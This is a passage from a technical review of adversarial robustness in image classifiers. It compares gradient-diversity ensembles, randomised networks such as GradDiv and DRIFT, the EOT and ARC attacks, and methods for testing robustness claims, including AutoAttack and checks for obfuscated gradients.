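| ADP, as Pang and colleagues reported it | 10 | 82.8 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 30.4 |
| ADP, re-tested | 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 50 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Cosine penalty of TRS alone | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine penalty, and shorter gradients at the image itself | 50 | 73.4 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
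| DVERGE | 50 | 69.2 | 28.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| Full TRS | 50 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

ADP's robustness almost disappears. The two rows come from separately trained networks, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference. But Yang and colleagues also report that the accuracy of ADP and GAL falls sharply as the number of attack steps increases, while that of TRS and DVERGE holds up. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also tests ADP, along with other defences, using attacks designed for each.

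The cosine penalty alone fails completely, as the example with the two losses suggests. Shortening the gradients throughout the neighbourhood makes a large difference, particularly at larger radii. Much of TRS's robustness may therefore come from each member being less sensitive, rather than from diversity. In their own comparison of the two terms, Yang and colleagues found that the smoothness term contributed slightly more, though both were important.

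Even TRS is far less robust than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 15.1% at a radius of 0.02, while the single network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy after a 20-step attack at the larger radius of 8/255, or 0.031. The networks differ, but the gap is so wide that gradient diversity is hard to recommend as the only defence against an attacker who knows the weights.

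### Results under attacks made on another model

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if ADP's training prevents transfer between networks, as claimed, then perturbations made on a substitute model should fail too. Yang and colleagues tested all their ensembles this way. They trained ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models as substitutes, and made 18 attempts per image with 50 steps each. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 0.06, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other method, including ADP, kept less than 6%. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.4, TRS kept more than 85%, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE, the next best.

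These figures depend on the choice of substitute models. An attacker who knows that the target uses TRS could train their own TRS ensemble, and its gradients might resemble the target's more closely than an ordinary ensemble's would. A transfer test of a diversity method should therefore include substitutes trained with the same method.

### Lower Lipschitz constants and transfer

Lipschitz normalisation could complement gradient diversity by making each network in an ensemble less sensitive, but it can also make the networks more likely to share vulnerabilities. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and limited the spectral norm of every dense and convolutional layer. As they lowered the limit, each network became more robust on its own, but perturbations that fooled one network became more likely to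 fool the others.

Their explanation starts from the assumption that both models' losses are L-Lipschitz, so a perturbation of length ε changes each average loss by at most Lε. The two losses on the perturbed inputs can therefore differ by at most 2Lε more than they did on the original inputs. If L is small, the models must respond similarly to the perturbation. This doesn't show that the perturbation fools both models, because both losses may stay low.

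This result doesn't contradict the TRS bound, in which shorter gradients make transfer less likely, because the two papers define transfer differently. Yang and colleagues measure how often a perturbation fools both models, out of all inputs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count only the inputs where the attack has already fooled the first model. Suppose an attack fools an ordinary model on 90% of images and transfers in half of those cases, so that both models fail on 45% of images. If normalisation lowers the attack's success on the first model to 40% and raises the transfer rate to 80%, both models fail on only 32%.

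Normalisation helped the ensembles overall in the paper's experiments. Against perturbations made on separately trained models, three ordinary ResNet-18 networks kept 30.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and three normalised ones kept 35.2%. But normalisation reduces the benefit of combining models. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, one normalised network kept 26.2%, three kept 26.4% and nine kept 27.5%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on this work, repeats the stronger conclusion that the higher transfer rate hinders the ensemble's robustness, but the figures support only the narrower claim that it limits the gain from extra members.

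The proposed remedy, LOTOS (Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training Robust Ensembles), makes corresponding layers of different members sensitive to different directions. Let A and B be the matrices of such a pair, and let v and v′ be the directions that A and B stretch most. The penalty for the pair is

$$\max\big(0, \|Av'\| - m\big) + \max\big(0, \|Bv\| - m\big),$$

where m is the length that each layer may still give to the other's direction. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.1 and another with entries 0.1 and 1 both have a spectral norm of 1. A change along the first coordinate passes through one at full size and through the other at a tenth. A smaller m reduces transfer but makes each member less robust alone.

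The method can include the k most stretched directions of each layer, but the paper uses only one. It proves that, for convolutions with one channel, suppressing this direction also limits nearby ones. For a 3 × 3 kernel with all weights equal to 1/9 on a 32 × 32 image, this bound is informative for only the first 36 of the 1,024 directions, because after that it exceeds 1, the most the layer can stretch any input. The experiments support the choice better, since using 15 directions lowered the transfer rate by less than one percentage point.

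LOTOS does not work with the strictest kind of Lipschitz normalisation. A square orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, so ‖Av′‖ is always 1 and the penalty can't change it. The normalised networks in the experiments also lack a useful certificate. A ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, so even if every layer has norm 1, the product rule gives a bound of 2⁸, or 256, before counting batch normalisation.

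The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. All the results for complete ensembles use perturbations made on other models.

| ResNet-18 ensemble | Ordinary layers | Layers normalised to 1 | Normalised, with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| Three members, also trained with TRS | 30.8 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
| Three members, separate experiment on ensemble size | 16.4 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
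| Nine members, same experiment | 17.0 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

For three members without TRS, adding LOTOS to normalisation gains only 1.1 points, about as much as the variation between runs. With nine members, it gains 17.6 points. In the three-member comparison without TRS, the attacker used ordinary and normalised networks but none trained with LOTOS, which may favour LOTOS. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used full knowledge of the weights to measure transfer from one member to another. This does not test an attack on the members' joint prediction, in which the attacker could follow the average gradient of all members.

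### Certified ensembles

Recent work also combines ensembles with randomised smoothing, where a majority vote over noisy copies of the input gives a guarantee. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks on noisy images, each to match the class probabilities of a teacher network. It varies the teachers' softmax temperature and, in the full version, the strength of the noise. The ensemble is the base classifier for smoothing. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate does not depend on whether the members' gradients differ, and diversity can only help by making the ensemble's answers steadier under noise.

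The table compares certified accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 at four L2 radii, all with σ = 0.5. The last two rows are the single networks of Jeong and Shin. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble.

| Classifier | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network in the CEAR comparison | 1 | 64 | 38 | 15 | 5 |
| SWEEN | 5 | 68 | 44 | 20 | 8 |
| CEAR, same noise level for all members | 5 | 70 | 44 | 25 | 11 |
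| CEAR, varied noise levels | 5 | 68 | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| Noise augmentation | 1 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| Consistency penalty, weight 10 | 1 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 |

CEAR improves on the baselines in its own comparison, but a single network trained with a consistency penalty certifies far more inputs at every radius above zero. CEAR's lead over a single network is also much smaller when compared with Jeong and Shin's better-trained version of the same baseline. The ensemble takes about five times as long per prediction as one network.

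The evidence that varied noise levels help is mixed. At σ = 0.5, the version without them is slightly better. At σ = 1, varied noise raises certified accuracy at radius 1 from 16% to 20%. On TinyImageNet with σ = 0.125, CEAR with varied noise reaches 26% certified accuracy at radius 0.3, compared with 25% for the best version without it, 18% for SWEEN and 13% for a single network.

Sadig and colleagues also measured transfer by attacking one member at a time and testing the perturbed images on the whole ensemble. At an L-infinity radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded against SWEEN in 60.1% of cases and against CEAR in 46.0%. Their 96.6% for a single network is not comparable, because that attack targeted the same network that made the prediction. Even 46% is high for an attack that uses only one of the five members, and an attack that used all five gradients would probably succeed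 more often.

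## Gradient diversity in randomised networks

An attacker who knows the weights of a fixed ensemble can compute the members' average gradient exactly. A randomised network makes this harder by randomising part of its computation each time it runs. Some designs add noise between the layers or resize the image at random, some sample every weight from a learned distribution, and others pick one of several trained networks at random. The attacker may know the distribution but not which sample from it will be used to classify the image. Unlike randomised smoothing, these defences have no robustness certificate, so the evidence for them is their accuracy under attack.

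### Averaging gradients over many draws

The standard attack on such networks is *expectation over transformation*. At each step, the attacker draws n versions of the network, computes the input gradient of each and follows the average:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(f_i(x^{t}), y)\Big)\Big).$$

The attack averages gradients over the network's randomness and is otherwise ordinary projected gradient descent. Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) show why averaging works in *GradDiv*. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the expected loss by the inner product of δ and the expected gradient, so the expected gradient gives the attacker's best small step.

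The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradients differ. Suppose all gradients have length 1, and let v be the gradient of a random draw. The length of its expected value, ρ = ‖𝔼v‖, is the *mean resultant length*. It is 1 when all the gradients are the same and 0 when they average to zero. The expected cosine between the gradients of two independent draws is 𝔼v · 𝔼v = ρ², so it can't be negative, whereas the members of a fixed ensemble can have opposing gradients.

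By the identity for the average gradient of an ensemble, the average of n draws has a length of about √((1 + (n − 1)ρ²)/n). Its component along the true mean is ρ on average, so the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true mean is roughly

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho^2}} .$$

With ρ = 0.6, this is 0.6 for one draw and 0.92 for ten. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.1 for one draw, 0.30 for ten and 0.71 for a hundred.

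Scattered gradients hinder the attack in two ways. They shorten the mean gradient, which limits the rise in expected loss however much computation the attacker uses. They also make the mean gradient harder to estimate, but the attacker can overcome this with more draws. A test with few draws can't separate the two effects.

### Penalties that scatter the gradients

GradDiv adds a penalty on aligned gradients to the training loss. For each image, the program draws three versions of the network, computes their input gradients and scales them to length 1. Lee and colleagues found three draws sufficient. They propose three penalties, written here for n gradients gᵢ with d entries each, where ρ̂ is the length of the gradients' average and G is the matrix with the gᵢ as columns.

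| Penalty | Formula | Lowest when the sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | $\frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{\hat\rho\,(d-\hat\rho)}{1-\hat\rho^2}$ | Cancel out |
| Mean cosine | $\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(g_i, g_j)$ | Cancel out |
| Determinant | $-\log\det(G^\top G)$ | Are perpendicular |

The concentration penalty is an estimate of the von Mises–Fisher distribution's concentration parameter, divided by d. This distribution is a counterpart of the bell curve for directions on a sphere, and the parameter is large when directions cluster. For a fixed n, both the concentration penalty and the mean cosine depend only on ρ̂, so they rank sets of gradients in the same order. They differ in strength, since the concentration penalty grows without limit as the gradients align. The determinant is the volume measure that Pang and colleagues applied to predictions. It also penalises opposite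 gradients, because they span no volume.

The penalty's weight stays at zero during a warm-up period and then rises linearly to its final value, which stabilises training. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasts 6 of the 200 training epochs, and the rise takes another 90. Lee and colleagues used held-out images to choose the penalty and its final weight for each dataset. The best penalty was concentration for MNIST, the determinant for CIFAR-10 and the mean cosine for STL10, a set of 96 × 96-pixel photographs in ten classes.

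An earlier method for Bayesian networks, which draw their weights from learned distributions, penalised almost the same quantity. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, take the direction u of the gradient of the network's output, rather than of its loss, and penalise

$$\sum_{j} \big(\mathbb{E}\,u_j\big)^2 ,$$

which is the squared mean resultant length. Their aim was to make the network rely equally on all pixels. Because u has length 1, the variances of its entries over the draws add up to 1 minus this penalty. Lowering the penalty therefore raises the total variance but doesn't spread it evenly, so a second penalty pushes each variance towards 1/d.

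A third penalty favours a large L1 length of u, to keep the network from depending on a few pixels. Under an L-infinity limit, however, a larger L1 length makes each draw more sensitive unless training also shortens the gradients. Bender and colleagues nevertheless report that their method outperformed an adversarially trained Bayesian network on CIFAR-10 without generating new adversarial examples during training.

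### A missing condition in GradDiv's theorem

Lee and colleagues support their penalties with a bound on the expected loss. If no gradient at an input is longer than M, their theorem states that a step of length α raises the expected loss by at most

$$\alpha M \rho + O(\alpha^2),$$

where ρ is now the mean resultant length of the gradients' directions. The proof in the 2021 preprint replaces every gradient with its direction multiplied by M, and claims that this can't shorten the average.

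That claim is false when the gradients have different lengths. Suppose the network has two equally likely draws, with gradients (1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). The gradients point in opposite directions, so ρ is 0 and, by the theorem, the expected loss can rise only by order α². But the average gradient is (0.45, 0), and a small step of length α along it raises the expected loss by about 0.45α. Replacing the second gradient with (−1, 0) removed the difference in length that the attacker can use.

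The theorem holds if all gradients at an input have the same length, or if their length is unrelated to their direction. Without such a condition, a correct bound needs another term. Let m be the average gradient length. Writing each gradient as m times its direction plus a remainder gives

$$\|\mathbb{E}\,g\| \;\le\; m\rho + \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\|g\| - m\,\big| .$$

In the example, m is 0.55 and both lengths differ from it by 0.45, so the bound is exactly 0.45. GradDiv's penalties don't depend on gradient length, so they can be low even when one draw's gradient dominates the average. Dabouei and colleagues' penalty on unequal lengths addresses this problem in fixed ensembles.

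Even the corrected bound covers only small steps. For an L-infinity attack, it would also have to use the L1 norm of the average direction instead of the L2 norm that GradDiv reduces. It also limits the expected loss rather than the number of wrong answers, which is what a user cares about.

### GradDiv's results

Lee and colleagues mainly tested GradDiv on Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained Bayesian network that learns a mean and a spread for each weight and averages 20 draws of the weights for each prediction. On the first MNIST test image, GradDiv reduced the resultant length of 100 sampled gradients from 0.64 to 0.15. One hundred perpendicular gradients would give 0.1, so little alignment remained. The increase in loss under an averaged attack fell by about 75%, roughly the same proportion as the resultant length.

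The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Attack | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN with GradDiv |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.78 | 77.51 |
| Projected gradient descent on one fixed draw | 66.32 | 75.72 |
| The same, with a new draw at each step | 50.31 | 59.24 |
| The same, averaging ten draws at each step | 43.39 | 45.88 |
| All attacks combined | 42.95 | 45.77 |

GradDiv's gain is 8.9 points when the attacker uses one new draw per step, but only 2.5 when the attacker averages ten draws. For all attacks combined, the gain is 2.8 points, and the GradDiv figure has a standard deviation of 1.63. An ordinary adversarially trained network kept 35.44% accuracy, so most of the advantage over that network comes from Adv-BNN itself.

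Ten draws are too few to be conclusive, because the defended network averages 20. The paper's supplement shows how GradDiv's gain over Adv-BNN, in percentage points, changes with more draws.

| Dataset and L-infinity radius | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | +6.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| STL10, 0.03 | +8.8 | +8.3 | +7.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | −4.2 | −4.7 | −5.1 |
| MNIST, 0.38 | +42.1 | +39.8 | +37.7 |

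On CIFAR-10, the gain almost disappears, which suggests that GradDiv mainly made the average gradient harder to estimate. On STL10, the gain persists, although GradDiv also raised accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 points. On MNIST, GradDiv lowers accuracy at 0.3, the radius used in training, and helps only at larger radii, so the large gain at 0.38 is of little use to someone who needs robustness at the training radius.

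Lee and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients and concluded that GradDiv does not cause them. An attack that uses no gradients left accuracy above 74% on CIFAR-10, so it was weaker than the averaged gradient attack. Where the averaged attack failed, 100,000 random perturbations also failed, which is weak evidence for their conclusion.

Other results in the same table are less reassuring. When the attacker uses a single fixed draw, the one-step attack reduces accuracy to 71.30%, while the 50-step attack reduces it only to 75.72%. The longer search probably fits the perturbation too closely to a draw that the network won't use to classify the image. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, leaves accuracy at 68.91% even with ten draws per step, although it is slightly stronger than the plain version on the ordinary adversarially trained network. APGD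 adjusts its steps according to whether the loss improves, and random draws probably make changes in the loss an unreliable guide. Running several well-known attacks therefore adds little evidence if most of them work poorly against randomness.

GradDiv also reduced transfer between individual draws. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, perturbations made on one draw left other draws with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 24% for Adv-BNN. But an attack that averaged 20 draws at the same radius reduced the GradDiv network's accuracy to 15.57%. The two tests used different penalties (determinant for transfer, concentration for the averaged attack), though Lee and colleagues found that the choice of penalty made little difference. A perturbation that works on most draws can exist even if attacks on single draws rarely find it.

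On MNIST at 0.38, averaging more than 20 draws weakened the attack on GradDiv, although more draws should give a better estimate of the expected gradient. A possible reason is that the perturbation with the highest expected loss is not always the one that causes the most wrong answers.

### Attacking individual members

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied this mismatch in ensembles that pick one of a few fixed networks for each prediction. An attacker can compute the expected gradient of such an ensemble exactly, without sampling, but Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that an attack on the expected loss can still miss harmful perturbations.

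For example, suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and an image lies 0.8 from each decision boundary. The ensemble picks either classifier with probability ½, and a perturbation may have an L2 length of up to 1. Moving the image just over 0.8 towards one boundary fools that classifier, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. The average gradient points diagonally between the two boundaries. Moving the image by 1 in that direction brings it only 0.71 closer to each boundary, which fools neither classifier. The ensemble therefore appears robust at this image when the attack follows the average gradient.

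Training for gradient diversity makes this failure more likely. If the two weight vectors were parallel, the average gradient would point straight at both boundaries. If they were opposite and equally long, the two gradients could cancel and the attack would not move the input, even though either classifier would be easy to fool on its own.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works through the ensemble's networks one at a time. It approximates each network as linear around the current image and estimates the direction of that network's nearest decision boundary. It then adds a step in that direction, rescales the perturbation to the allowed size and keeps the result if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen. For two-class linear members that all classify the image correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists, but the proof does not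 cover deep networks.

They used ARC to re-test boosted adversarial training, Pinot and colleagues' 2020 method. It trains one network adversarially and a second on perturbed images made for the first, then predicts with the first network about 90% of the time and the second otherwise, choosing at random. For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the ensemble kept 61.1% accuracy under the attack on the expected loss, compared with 45.7% for the first network alone. ARC reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 40.7%. The ensemble also proved less robust than the first network alone for all five network designs, under both L2 and L-infinity perturbations.

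This result follows if the attacker can always fool the second network. That network then contributes almost nothing on images where the first is robust, and 90% of 45.7% is 41.1%. Adding ten random restarts to the older attack did not reveal the problem, and raised the measured accuracy to 62.95%. Restarts keep the perturbation with the highest expected loss, so they can't correct an attack that has the wrong objective.

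Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble of three DVERGE networks, picking one at random with equal probability. Each network kept about 87% accuracy under perturbations made on the others. At 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under the attack on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC. If at least one network had been right on every image, expected accuracy would have been at least 33.3%. For it to fall to 14.9%, ARC must have made all three networks wrong on more than half the images. As with GradDiv, the networks shared a weakness even though perturbations transferred poorly between them.

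These results do not apply directly to GradDiv on Adv-BNN, because averaging 20 draws makes a single misclassified draw less likely to determine the prediction. They matter most for systems that run a single random network to save computation.

### When a random choice helps

Randomisation can still help under the right conditions. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived an exact condition for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be their robust errors, and let P be the share of inputs where the attacker can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. A random choice does better than the better classifier alone if and only if

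$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2| .$$

The best choice is then to pick each classifier with probability ½, which gives a robust error of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. If the condition fails, always running the more robust classifier is optimal.

The proof sorts inputs into five groups, according to whether the attacker can fool neither classifier, only the first, only the second, both with the same perturbation, or both but only with different perturbations. Randomisation reduces the worst-case error in the last group, because the attacker has to choose one classifier to attack and the system may use the other. In the groups where only one classifier is vulnerable, using the weaker classifier half the time lowers accuracy if it makes more errors than the stronger one.

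If both classifiers have a robust error of 50% and P is 20%, choosing between them at random with equal probability reduces the error to 40%. If the second classifier's error is 75% instead, the formula gives 52.5%, which is worse than using the first alone. Gradient diversity can help by increasing P, but not if it makes one classifier much weaker. Boosted adversarial training has this problem because its second network has almost no robustness of its own.

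Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that a larger ensemble's robust error is at least the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where ηₖ is the kth-lowest robust error among its members, and at most the error of the worst member. Five classifiers with errors of 50% each could therefore reach 10% at best. These results hold for any kind of classifier and any closed and bounded set of perturbations. But a user can't determine the true errors from them, since accuracy under attack gives only lower bounds on those errors.

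The practical gains are much smaller than the theory allows. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network. It trains each new network on perturbations that target the whole ensemble, including the new member, and periodically recalculates the probabilities. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent under ARC at 8/255. The randomised ensembles have five members, or four if they are made of ResNet-18 networks.

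| Network design | Single network | Independently trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

The independently trained members differ only in their random starting weights, yet they account for most of the gain. Evaluations of proposed diversity penalties for randomised ensembles should include this baseline.

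The clearer advantage is reduced computation. With four ResNet-20 networks, BARRE reached 46.44% accuracy, compared with 46.34% for MRBoost, which runs every network in its ensemble for each prediction. BARRE needed a quarter of the computation per prediction, though it has to store just as many networks.

The guarantee from choosing a network at random applies to one prediction at a time. If an image fools one of five equally likely networks, a single attempt has a 20% chance of success, but ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. A system that lets users submit the same image repeatedly loses much of the benefit unless it also limits or records their attempts.

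### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) applies gradient diversity to small image filters instead of whole networks. It places four filters in front of a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed, and for each prediction the image passes through one filter picked at random. Each filter adds the output of two 3 × 3 convolutions to the image, so the filters need little memory or computation.

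The training loss rewards correct predictions on unaltered images and on images perturbed to fool the classifier without filters. Two further terms penalise the squared cosine between the filters' input gradients, one for the filters alone and one for the filters together with the classifier. As in TRS, the aim is to make the gradients perpendicular. The program picks a random direction in the output and compares the input gradients for that direction through each filter, which avoids computing complete Jacobians.

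Guesmi and Shafique also state a bound in which the chance that a perturbation transfers from one filter to another is proportional to the squared cosine between their gradients. Their proof sketch doesn't support this, because to first order the second filter's loss rises in proportion to the cosine itself. When the cosine is 0.1, that is ten times its square. The bound also leaves out transfer through curvature, which TRS is designed to limit.

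Guesmi and Shafique's main ImageNet results come from an attack that averages five draws per step. With a vision transformer at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, DRIFT was 56.74% accurate under projected gradient descent and 80.48% accurate on unaltered images. Without the two diversity terms, accuracy under attack was 8.47%. Their test with more draws shows that these figures overstate the defence. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the same transformer.

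| L-infinity radius | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96 | 77.20 | 76.14 |
| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, increasing the number of random draws from 5 to 20 lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, and accuracy is still falling at 20. With only four filters, an attacker can instead run each filter once and get the exact average gradient in four passes, one fewer than in the main tests. Five random draws miss any particular filter 24% of the time. A convincing test would use both the exact average gradient and an attack such as ARC that targets the filters individually.

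Another attack in the paper computes gradients as if the filters returned the image unchanged. It leaves 60.19% accuracy on a ResNet, a figure that Guesmi and Shafique highlight. Their attack through the actual filters leaves 53.78%, which is more relevant because the filters are differentiable, so an attacker has no reason to ignore them. Many of the paper's percentages are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of about 189 images and a sampling error of up to 3.6 points.

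As evidence against obfuscated gradients, Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss around an image in two random directions and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. The plot extends only 3/255 in L2 along each direction, but an L-infinity change of 4/255 can move a 224 × 224-pixel image more than 500 times as far. They also confirmed that the computed gradients match small measured changes in the loss. This shows that the gradients are accurate near the image, but it doesn't rule out harmful perturbations further away that an attack averaging over five draws fails to find.

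## Testing a claim of robustness

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so an evaluator should try to lower it as far as possible before anyone relies on it. The evaluator first restates the claim precisely and reproduces the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, then runs a standard set of attacks, and finally designs an attack for the particular defence. Any certificates that come with the network also need testing.

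### Restating the claim and reproducing the model

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.031 against an attacker with full access to the model. A robustness claim also has to specify which output must stay the same.

A claim of robustness should state what the attacker knows, such as the architecture, weights, training method and training data. For a randomised defence, it should also state whether the attacker knows the random values or only their distribution. Athalye and colleagues think that for a claim to be convincing, the attacker must at least know the architecture and training method and be able to query the model. They also object to artificial limits on computation, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps, because making an attack take ten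 seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

The next step is to run the model on unaltered inputs. If its accuracy differs from the published figure, the evaluator may have left out a rescaling step or kept batch normalisation in training mode. An attack with a radius of zero should give the same accuracy. The evaluator should also check that every perturbed image lies within the stated radius after clipping and rounding.

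Getting a defence's code to run can take more work than attacking it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 211 papers on distinct defences with public code, but got the code of only 46 to run. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of effort because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, which doesn't mean their results were wrong.

### Running a standard suite

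Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, the suite used for many of the CIFAR-10 results in this field, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune.

| Attack | Method | Uses gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Projected gradient descent that sets its own step size | Yes |
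| APGD with a loss based on score differences | The same search, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores | Yes |
| FAB | Search for the shortest change that alters the prediction, aimed at the same nine classes | Yes |
| Square Attack | Random changes, of which it keeps those that bring the scores closer to a mistake | No |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the radius. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

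An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Different attacks succeed on different images, so the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. One CIFAR-10 defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which deliberately disrupts the gradients. Its published accuracy under attack was 52.4%. Its accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3% and 79.3% under the three gradient-based attacks, 20.4% under Square Attack, and 18.5% under all four combined.

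Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Even so, they call AutoAttack a minimum test. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by a single independent researcher, cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

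*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. Where the second figure is lower, AutoAttack has overestimated the defence's robustness.

### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

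Athalye and colleagues identify three main causes of obfuscated gradients, which lead an attack to miss harmful perturbations. A step with no derivative, or a numerical error, can make the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness makes any single gradient unreliable. In very deep computations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first cause. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. Small changes to a pixel usually leave this row unchanged, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. The attack proposed with the defence left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 50% at a radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they computed predictions but used a smooth approximation of it when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.

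They list five results that suggest such a failure.

| Result | Why it points to a failing attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one | The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it |
| An attack without gradients, or one made on another model, beats an attack with full access | An attacker with full access could use the same perturbation |
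| Success stays below 100% when the radius is very large | The attacker could replace the image completely |
| Random sampling finds harmful changes where a gradient attack finds none | A working search should do better than guessing |
| A much larger radius brings no more success | The larger radius also allows every perturbation that the smaller one allows |

The second sign had already appeared in the results for thermometer encoding. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 80% accuracy under the attack with full access to the model but only 67% under perturbations made on another model. The improved attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

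Sometimes a reported accuracy is higher than is mathematically possible. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity radius of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so a deterministic classifier can be right on at most 10% of images from ten equally common classes. A paper proposing a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at this radius, and took the fall in accuracy at larger radii as evidence that the defence did not obfuscate gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry traced the problem to repeated logarithms in the code, which made the gradients numerically unstable. By removing these steps when computing the attack, they reduced accuracy at a radius of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

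A defence that shows none of these signs may still have obfuscated gradients. The signs come from comparing attacks, and the comparisons look normal if every attack has the same flaw. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with a defence that adds learned amounts of noise inside the network. The defence had passed all five checks. They trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at a radius of 4/255. The noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

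Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but later papers used it as a sufficient test. Popovic and colleagues give as an example the paper on GradDiv, the gradient diversity method for randomised networks. They recommend adding attacks that average over random draws, but say that even this may miss some cases.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

An *adaptive attack* is one the evaluator designs after the defence is final, using everything known about how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence with the simplest method that could work and adding complexity only when that fails. They also check that a higher attack loss means a more harmful perturbation, since otherwise even perfectly maximising the loss may not produce a successful attack. How to adapt the attack depends on the family of defence.

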